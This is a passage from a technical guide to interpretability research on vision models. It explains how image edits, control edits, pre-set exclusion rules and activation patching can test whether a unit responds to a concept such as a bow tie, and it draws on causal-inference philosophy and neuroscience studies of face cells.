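The difference a(x_bg) − a(x) estimates how much the stray changes alone affect the unit. In an invented example, the activation is 9.0 on the original and 2.0 after the removal. If it is 8.6 on the composite, the stray changes account for little of the drop. If it is 5.0, they may account for more than half. This comparison is a suggestion, not an established test. The composite has a seam around the bow tie, and the effects of the removal and the stray changes needn't add up exactly.

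### Four control edits

Control edits directly measure how a particular unit responds to an editor's side effects, which no distance measure can show. Each kind covers a different side effect.

As a control, the researcher can ask the editor to return the image unchanged. This shows the effect of encoding and regenerating the picture, including any change in colour, grain or size. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* used this control with whole models rather than single units. The control probably understates the side effects of a real removal, because the editor doesn't have to fill a hole or change the lighting around it.

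One control is to remove a different object of about the same size as the bow tie, such as a brooch, which requires a similar edit. Like the random masks used to test a fill, the brooch should be about as far from the centre of the image as the bow tie. It also shouldn't fit any rival hypothesis, so a necktie would be a poor choice. *Counterfactual Tests* made a similar comparison by having a language model sort the removed objects into those relevant to the question and those that should make no difference. Because the sorting came after the edits, the two groups may differ in size or position. In a unit test, matched objects should be chosen in advance.

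Replacing the object with another of its kind, such as one bow tie with a different one, edits the same part of the image as removing it would but keeps the concept, so the activation should stay high. If it falls a lot, the unit may respond only to some bow ties, such as red ones, or to an accidental detail of the original. In either case, the description of the unit needs more work. Recolouring the original bow tie is a smaller change that also keeps its shape and position.

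A result that holds with two image editors is less likely to come from the tendencies of either one. For example, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-Image-1 tends to beautify pictures, while FLUX.1 Kontext [max] keeps their original appearance. Ding and colleagues tested one vision-language model with both FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, and its consistency scores were 0.60 and 0.61. When a different language model chose the concepts and judged the answers, the scores were 0.54 and 0.53, so changing the language model affected the scores more than changing the editor. These are averages over whole benchmarks, and an individual unit could still react differently to the two editors' images. Both editors may also make the same mistake, such as removing the collar along with the bow tie.

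The following activations are invented. The unit's activation on the original portrait is 9.0.

| Edit | First editor | Second editor |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Brooch removed | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Different bow tie | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Bow tie replaced by plain shirt | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The more a control disturbs the picture, the more the activation falls, but removal lowers it far more than any control does. After subtracting the fall for the different bow tie, the strictest control here, removal still lowers the activation by 5.5 with the first editor and 4.6 with the second. With only the no-change control, the figure for the first editor would have been 6.7.

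### Rules for discarding edit pairs

With so many failed edits, researchers have to discard some pairs, but they shouldn't use the unit's activation to decide which ones. Suppose a unit doesn't respond to bow ties, and removing them changes its activation by random, normally distributed amounts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who assumes that an edit has failed whenever the activation doesn't fall will discard about half of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the activation always falls, by 0.8 on average, so the unit looks like a reliable bow-tie detector.

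A researcher might make the same mistake less obviously by rerunning the editor with new random seeds until the activation falls. Discarding pairs according to their distance in the tested model is also risky, because the unit is part of that model and its activation tends to change when the units around it change. It's safer to report these distances, and the activations on composite images, without using them to exclude anything.

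The rules for keeping a pair should therefore use only the images and the instruction, and the researcher should set them before running the vision model. For example, a pair might stay in the test if a detector no longer finds a bow tie, at least 95% of the pixels outside the mask are nearly unchanged, and a person who hasn't seen the activations agrees that the tie is gone. The researcher should also set the number of retries in advance. Helbling's group made four edits at a time and tried up to three versions of the instruction, which is harmless because their checks used only the images.

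Control edits have to pass the same tests outside the mask as removals. Otherwise the controls will contain more stray changes than the removals, and subtracting their effect will understate the effect of the concept. If a photograph's control fails, the researcher should drop its removal too, because a paired test needs both. When comparing several units or models, the researcher should use the same pairs for all of them, as *Counterfactual Tests* did for its eight models.

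Even fair rules for excluding failed edits change which photographs remain. Edits are more likely to pass when the object is large, stands apart from its surroundings and casts little shadow. If only a third of the pairs pass, the result applies to photographs like the ones in those pairs, and the unit may behave differently on a small bow tie half hidden by a beard. The researcher should report how many pairs each rule removed and what kinds of photograph they were. It also helps to give the mean activation change for all pairs as well as for those that passed. If removals fail often, the mean fall will be smaller across all pairs, but a fall that appears only after the exclusions needs an explanation.

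## What a fall or a rise in activation shows

The model always gives the same activation for the same image, so if a unit's activation falls from 9.0 on a portrait to 2.0 on the edited copy, the pixels that the edit changed must have caused the fall. Strictly, this shows only that something the edit changed affects this unit in this image. That conclusion holds even if the edit was poor, and testing more photographs extends it only to those photographs.

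### From a fall to "this unit detects bow ties"

The description "detects bow ties" goes much further. To reach it, a researcher has to assume all of the following:

1. The edit removed the bow tie. If the editor replaced a red bow tie with a blue one, the activation may have fallen because of the colour.
2. The edit changed nothing else that affects the unit. An editor that also removes the collar or lightens the wallpaper may break this assumption.
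3. The unit responds to the bow tie and not to a property that came with it. Removing a black bow tie also removes a dark patch, a symmetrical outline and a piece of shiny cloth.
4. The bow tie is enough to activate the unit. Some units may respond to a bow tie only when there is a face above it.
5. Nothing outside the description activates the unit just as well. A unit that responds to bow ties and to ribbons on gift boxes would pass every test on portraits.
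6. The test photographs resemble the images that the description has to cover.

Inspecting the images and running control edits can support the assumptions about the edit. The other assumptions are about the unit, and they could be false even if the editor were perfect.

The word chosen to name a concept is also an assumption. Hesse and colleagues define a concept as any family of image patterns that have the same effect on a unit, and treat its name as a description added afterwards. Such a family may not match any dictionary word. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, a study of neurons, raises the similar worry that people's own perceptual biases affect how they interpret what a neuron responds to.

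### Five small units

Invented units with known formulas show how easily a single test can mislead. A is 1 if an image contains a bow tie and 0 if it doesn't, and B is the same for a face. "max(0, …)" is a ReLU. The last unit is a channel for which the researcher records the maximum activation across positions, and A₁ and A₂ are the values of A at two positions.

Each removal starts from the image that activates the unit most, as most published removals do. For the "either" and "both" units, that image contains a bow tie and a face. For the unit with two positions, it contains two bow ties, and the editor removes one of them.

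| Unit | Activation | A removed from the top image | A inserted, B absent | A inserted, B present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | max(0, 2A − 1) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Either | max(0, 2A + 2B − 1) | 3 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| Both | max(0, 2A + 2B − 3) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| A without B | max(0, 2A − 2B) | 2 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Two positions | max(A₁, A₂) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

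Removing the bow tie lowers the activation of the first four units. A researcher who ran only this test would label all four "bow ties", but that label fully describes only one of them. They would also conclude that the unit with two positions is unrelated to bow ties, although it responds only to them.

Inserting a bow tie into an image without a face leads to different mistakes. The "both" unit doesn't react, so it looks unrelated to bow ties, although it is never active without one. The "A without B" unit reacts, so it looks like a plain bow-tie detector. If the bow tie is inserted under a face instead, the "both" unit looks like the plain detector and the "A without B" unit looks unrelated to bow ties.

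The "either" unit is the hardest to identify because its activation changes in the same direction as the plain detector's in all three tests. Editing only the bow tie cannot show that a face also activates the unit. The only clue is that its activation falls only to 1 after the removal, so something still in the picture must be activating it. Inserting a face into an image with neither concept shows that a face activates the unit, since the activation rises from 0 to 1. Researchers could practise on such cases with MAIA's artificial "or" and conditional units, whose concepts are known in advance.

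Covering every combination of two concepts takes four images, but ten concepts would take 1,024, so researchers can only test the rival explanations that seem plausible.

The size of an effect also depends on what else is in the image. For the "both" unit, inserting a bow tie raises the activation by 1 if there is a face and by 0 if there isn't. The causal concept effect averages over images, so it would be 0.9 on a test set where 90% of the images contain a face and 0.1 on one where 10% do. Both numbers are correct, but interpreting either one requires knowing how many of the test images contain a face.

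### Why an unchanged activation doesn't refute the hypothesis

Removing a concept can leave the activation unchanged even if the unit responds to that concept. The editor may have left the bow tie in place, or the image may contain another one, as with the two-position unit.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the general problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to break it. If either rock were removed, the other would still break the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller writes about components inside networks, but the argument also applies to objects in an image.

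It is less clear how often this happens in networks. Mueller acknowledges that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference. For example, the activation of the "either" unit falls from 3 to 1 when one of its two causes disappears. But reading a channel by its maximum creates overdetermination whenever a picture contains two copies of the concept, so it helps to record the average too.

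One cause can also act as a backup for another. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a gene complex that produces a trait, and a second that produces the same trait but becomes active only if someone disables the first. Disabling the first complex therefore changes nothing visible. To test the first complex, a geneticist keeps the backup disabled while switching the first on and off. The same procedure works for images. If a wedding photograph shows two men in bow ties, the researcher removes one tie, then compares the picture with and without the other.

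The floor at zero can hide an effect too. Suppose an image contains a bow tie but no face, and the researcher removes the tie. Before the ReLU, the "both" unit's value falls by 2, from 2 − 3 = −1 to −3. After the ReLU, it is 0 for both images.

Two effects of the same edit can also cancel. If removing the bow tie lowers the activation by 2 and exposing the collar button raises it by 2, the activation doesn't change.

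An unchanged activation after the bow tie is removed counts as evidence if the activation started well above zero, the photograph had only one bow tie, and a person has confirmed that it is gone. Something else in the photograph is then enough to keep the unit active. This contradicts the claim that the unit responds only to bow ties, but not the claim that it responds to bow ties. Testing that second claim requires an insertion test.

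### Clean interventions and fat-handed ones

A fall doesn't confirm the hypothesis either, because the edit may have acted through something other than the concept. Woodward's entry sets out four conditions that a change must meet to count as an *intervention*, meaning a change that isolates the effect of one cause. Applied to a bow tie, they are:

- The edit alone determines whether the picture contains a bow tie.
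- The edit affects the activation only through the bow tie.
- Nothing that led to the edit also affects the activation by another route.
- The edit leaves the unit's other causes as they were.

The condition on how images are chosen for editing fails if a researcher adds bow ties only to sharp, well-lit portraits and compares them with blurry portraits of other people. Comparing each edited picture with its own original avoids this problem.

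Woodward uses the placebo effect to show why an experimenter's change must affect the outcome only through the variable being tested. Suppose patients take a drug that does nothing, but recover because they believe in it. The experimenter caused their recovery by giving them the drug, even though the drug itself had no effect. Control edits in image tests serve the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial.

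A *fat-handed* intervention changes several causes at once. *Algorithmic Recourse (2020)* gives the example of finding a higher-paying job, which changes both a person's income and their length of employment. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use light to activate neurons made sensitive to it. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* that a wide beam usually stimulates many neurons, any of which could have caused the recorded response.

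Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, work out what the change in an outcome after an intervention measures. If the intervention also affects the outcome by a route other than its target, the target's own effect is only part of the total. Suppose a bow tie adds 3 to a unit's activation and a collar adds 1. If an edit meant to remove the bow tie also removes the collar, the activation falls by 4. A control edit that removes only the collar lowers the activation by 1, and subtracting this leaves 3, the bow tie's own effect.

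Subtracting the control's effect works only if the effects are additive, and they aren't for the "both" unit. If B now stands for the collar, removing the tie and the collar together lowers the activation from 1 to 0, and so does removing the collar alone. The subtraction gives a net effect of 0, although the unit can't become active without a bow tie. It is therefore better to fix the edit so that the collar stays than to subtract the collar's effect afterwards.

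### Properties that come with the concept

Some fat-handedness would remain even with a perfect editor. A black bow tie consists of dark cloth in a certain shape, so nobody can remove the bow tie and keep the dark cloth in that shape. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter analyse this relation between a whole and its parts using the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of events inside the leaf's cells, including a sudden release of potassium. A touch can't change the folding without changing the cells, so Baumgartner and Gebharter regard the touch as a common cause of both, not as a clean change to the folding.

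Woodward later relaxed the conditions so that a change to a whole may also act through what makes it up. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that this causes difficulties for theories about how parts make up a mechanism. For an image test, the relaxed conditions are reasonable, because a fall in activation caused by losing the tie's dark cloth is still an effect of losing the tie. But the same fall then supports "responds to bow ties" and "responds to dark cloth at the collar" equally well.

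Only edits that change an object's properties separately can show which of them a unit responds to. If removing a black bow tie lowers the activation from 6 to 0, the researcher can recolour the tie white in one copy of the image and replace it with a plain black patch of the same size in another. A unit that responds to the shape should stay near 6 with the white tie and drop with the black patch, and a unit that responds to dark cloth should do the opposite. If both edits lower the activation to about 3, shape and colour both contribute. Cue-conflict images separate texture from shape in the same way.

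Broad concepts have a related problem. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* illustrates it with an imagined trial in which patients whose diet keeps their total cholesterol at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high level. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can come from medium levels of both or from high LDL and low HDL, and these combinations have very different effects. Changing "total cholesterol" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, even in a perfectly randomised trial.

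*Lost in Aggregation (2026)* points out that treating a change in a total as an experiment assumes a clean change in every component, although the experimenter may control only the total.

"Insert a dog" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a unit gains 3 from a long snout and loses 3 from floppy ears. German shepherds and basset hounds both have long snouts, but only basset hounds have floppy ears. Inserting a German shepherd therefore raises the activation by 3, while inserting a basset hound doesn't change it. A test with equal numbers of the two breeds gives an average rise of 1.5, which matches neither breed. Reporting the results for each breed separately would reveal the difference, and editing only the ears would show that they cause it.

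### Does removing a lamp include removing its light?

A lamp in a photograph also lights the wall behind it. If an editor removes the lamp, whether to remove its light too depends on which effect the researcher wants to measure. The lamp's *total effect* includes everything that follows from it, including the light, while its *direct effect* is the effect of the lamp when the light stays the same.

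Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for the lamp's own appearance plus 3 for a brightly lit wall.

| | Wall lit | Wall dark |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp in the picture | 5 | 2 |
| No lamp in the picture | 3 | 0 |

Removing the lamp and its light lowers the activation from 5 to 0, so the total effect is a fall of 5. Removing the lamp but keeping the light lowers it to 3, so the direct effect is a fall of 2.

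The argument for removing the light along with the lamp is that a lit lamp always lights something. If the question is how the unit's activation would differ without the lamp in the room, the light's effect on the activation is part of the answer. Leftover light, like a leftover shadow, can also lead an inpainting model to paint another lamp.

The argument for keeping a lamp's light in the image when removing the lamp is that "responds to lamps" is usually a claim about how lamps look. A unit that responds only to lit walls would show a large total effect for lamps, so a researcher might label it "lamp" even though it would respond just as strongly to a sunlit wall. Keeping the light shows that this label is wrong.

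The direct effect is the better test of a description that names an object, and the total effect better predicts what happens when the object is absent. The researcher should choose between them before editing, because the editing tool may otherwise determine which one is measured. If the object is a lamp, pasting the original pixels back outside a tight mask keeps its light on the wall, while a tool trained on before-and-after photographs is meant to erase that light. Two researchers could therefore remove the same lamp and measure falls of 2 and 5 without either making a mistake.

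All four combinations in the table can occur in real photographs. A wall may be lit by a lamp just outside the frame, and a photograph can show a lamp and a dark wall if the lamp is off. The design resembles one in *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms (2026)*, a paper on medical trials. The paper divides a treatment into one component that affects the outcome directly and another that affects whether patients die, and describes a hypothetical four-group trial that varies each component independently.

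In other cases, the direct effect is harder to measure. For a person standing on a sunlit floor, it would require an impossible picture in which the person's shadow starts at an empty spot. Dong similarly argues that the total effect of a person's sex on their choice of college major may be well defined, but that the direct effect, with sex bias held constant, probably can't be measured because all the data come from societies where that bias exists.

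The two routes can also work against each other. Woodward's entry gives the general case. If X affects Y directly with strength a, and also affects Z with strength b, which in turn affects Y with strength c, then the total effect is

total effect = a + b · c

The total effect is zero when a = −b · c. If the lamp's appearance raises a unit's activation by 2 and its light lowers the activation by 2, removing both leaves it unchanged. The total effect is then zero, but the lamp still has a direct effect of 2, which the researcher can find by removing the lamp and keeping the light.

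### Face cells and hidden faces

An object's surroundings can also activate a unit when the object is absent. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) found this in neurons that seemed to be plain face detectors. The researchers recorded from face-selective areas in two macaque monkeys. In a standard test, which showed one object at a time in the part of the visual field where the neurons were most sensitive, the neurons responded strongly to faces and weakly to bodies. Earlier studies had found the same and concluded that the brain processes faces and bodies largely separately.

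They then showed the monkeys large photographs of whole scenes, moving each photograph so that different parts of it fell on that sensitive region. The cells responded to the faces, as expected. But cells in one area, the middle lateral face patch, also responded to places where an object hid the face, or where a mask, basket or paper bag covered it. These responses were stronger than the average response to the rest of the picture. In the two monkeys, responses to visible faces stood out after 92 and 97 milliseconds, and responses to hidden faces stood out later, after 119 and 139 milliseconds.

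A small part of the head might still have been visible in some pictures, or the covering object might have activated the cells. To test the second possibility, Arcaro and colleagues edited pictures so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells responded more to the copy above the body. In another experiment, the researchers varied what was in the face's position and whether a body was below it.

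| In the face's position | Body below | No body |
|---|---|---|
| Face | strong response | equally strong response |
| Face-shaped patch of noise | response | weaker response |
| Object that isn't a face | response | no response |

A body affected the cells' activation only when there was no clear face. Arcaro and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which a visible face already activates the cells about as strongly as possible.

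A simple formula reproduces most of this pattern. Let F be 1 if there is a face and 0 otherwise, let B be 1 if there is a body below and 0 otherwise, and let the activation be the larger of F and 0.6 · B, where 0.6 is an invented value. A photograph of a whole person gives 1. Removing the body leaves the activation at 1, so the body seems irrelevant. Removing only the face lowers it to 0.6, which could look like a failed edit. The activation is 0 only when both are missing, and the body affects it only when there is no face.

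The most informative result came from headless bodies, which Arcaro and colleagues showed at eight orientations and many positions. The cells responded most when the place where the head should have been fell on their sensitive region, largely regardless of the body's orientation. "Detects faces" is therefore too narrow a description of these cells, and "detects faces or bodies" is too broad, because a body in the face's position has little effect. "Responds to a place where a face is or should be" fits better, although the cells also responded when the feet of a headless body fell on their sensitive region.

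The evidence comes from only two monkeys, and the main analyses combine all the recording sites in an area. In one of the monkeys, the effect was weaker in the other recorded area, where responses to hidden faces were significant but those to masked faces and to objects above bodies were not. *The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex* found something similar in people. Three face-selective brain areas responded more to a head without facial features than to objects if the body around it implied a face. When the body parts were wrongly arranged, only one area did so, and only late.

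Arcaro's group also tested whether ordinary training can link faces and bodies in an artificial network. They showed AlexNet 240 pictures from six categories. In its deep layers, the activation patterns for faces and headless bodies overlapped, although AlexNet had never learned to classify either. Untrained versions didn't show this overlap. The comparison covers whole layers, so it doesn't prove that any single unit responds when the face is missing. But it gives a reason to expect units whose activation stays high after an editor removes a face and leaves the body.

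If a unit's activation falls only partly after a removal, the researcher should not assume that the editor failed, because the surroundings may also activate the unit. The researcher can check by removing the surroundings as well, leaving the edited region alone on a plain background. If the remaining activation disappears, it came from the surroundings.

### What drives a unit and what the model uses it for

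Editing an image tests how the picture affects the unit, but the unit's role depends on how the unit affects the model's answer. So even if the unit passes every test and bow ties do drive it, this doesn't show that the model uses the unit to recognise bow ties, or for anything else.

Even if the unit depends on the bow tie and the answer depends on the unit, the answer may not depend on the bow tie. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, since without it there would have been no danger.

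A network can behave in the same way. Suppose units U and V both go from 0 to 1 when a picture contains a bow tie, and the score for some class is U − V plus terms that bow ties don't affect. Adding a bow tie raises both units, so the score doesn't change, but raising U alone would increase it. U therefore responds to bow ties and the score depends on U, even though the score doesn't depend on bow ties.

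To find out what a unit contributes, a researcher can change its activation inside the network, a method called activation patching. The procedure, adapted here to an edit pair, has three steps:

1. Run the edited image and save the unit's activation. For a channel, save the whole grid.
2. Run the original image, but replace the unit's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and compare the model's output with its output on the unaltered original.

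In an invented example, the score for the class "bow tie" is 12.0 on the original image and 4.0 on the edited one. Replacing only this unit's activation on the original image gives a score of 11.0. Removing the bow tie therefore lowers the score by 8.0 points, but the unit accounts for only 1.0 of them in this test.

The reverse test may give a different number. If the researcher runs the edited image with the unit's activation from the original, the score might rise from 4.0 to 7.0. The unit adds much more to the score when other units aren't already signaling a bow tie. Mueller recommends testing in both directions because lowering one component at a time misses causes that others can replace. In some language models, other components take over when a researcher disables one, so the effect of replacing a single unit's activation can understate its role.

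Knowing what drives a unit can be useful even when the effect on the output is small. Mueller studied a learned feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps to continue lists. An earlier analysis had kept only the components that directly changed the model's output, so it didn't explain how this feature arose. Mueller searched for whatever raised the feature itself and found a chain in which early features responded to particular numbers, later ones to lists of numbers, and still later ones to increasing sequences. This showed that the feature responds mainly to numerical order.

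A change in the predicted class is weak evidence about any one unit, because the class score combines many units. Measuring a unit's activation on the original and edited images can support a claim about what drives the unit, but a claim about how the model uses the unit also requires activation patching.

The table lists common results, the claim each one justifies, and a useful next test. Unless noted otherwise, the entries apply when the edits have been checked and control edits changed the activation much less than the edit under test.

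| Result | Justified claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Removal lowers the activation | Something that the edit removed raises the activation in these images | Change the concept's colour and texture separately, and insert the concept elsewhere |
| Removal lowers it, but insertion into other scenes doesn't raise it | The concept, or something removed with it, matters in its usual surroundings | Insert the concept together with those surroundings, and read the unit before the ReLU |
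| Insertion raises it, but removal doesn't lower it | The inserted content can activate the unit, and something else keeps it active in the original | Look for a second copy, then remove the surroundings too |
| Neither edit changes it | These edits had no measurable effect on the unit in these images | Start from images with a higher activation, and read the unit before the ReLU |
| Removal raises it | The concept lowered the activation (an encoded absence), or the replacement raised it | Repeat with a different replacement, and insert the concept into a scene that activates the unit |
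| Removing a rival concept lowers it as much | The description is too narrow, or both concepts are necessary | Insert each concept without the other |
| Removal lowers it, insertion raises it, and rival concepts change it little | The unit responds to the concept in images like these | Test other kinds of image, then patch the activation to measure its effect on the output |
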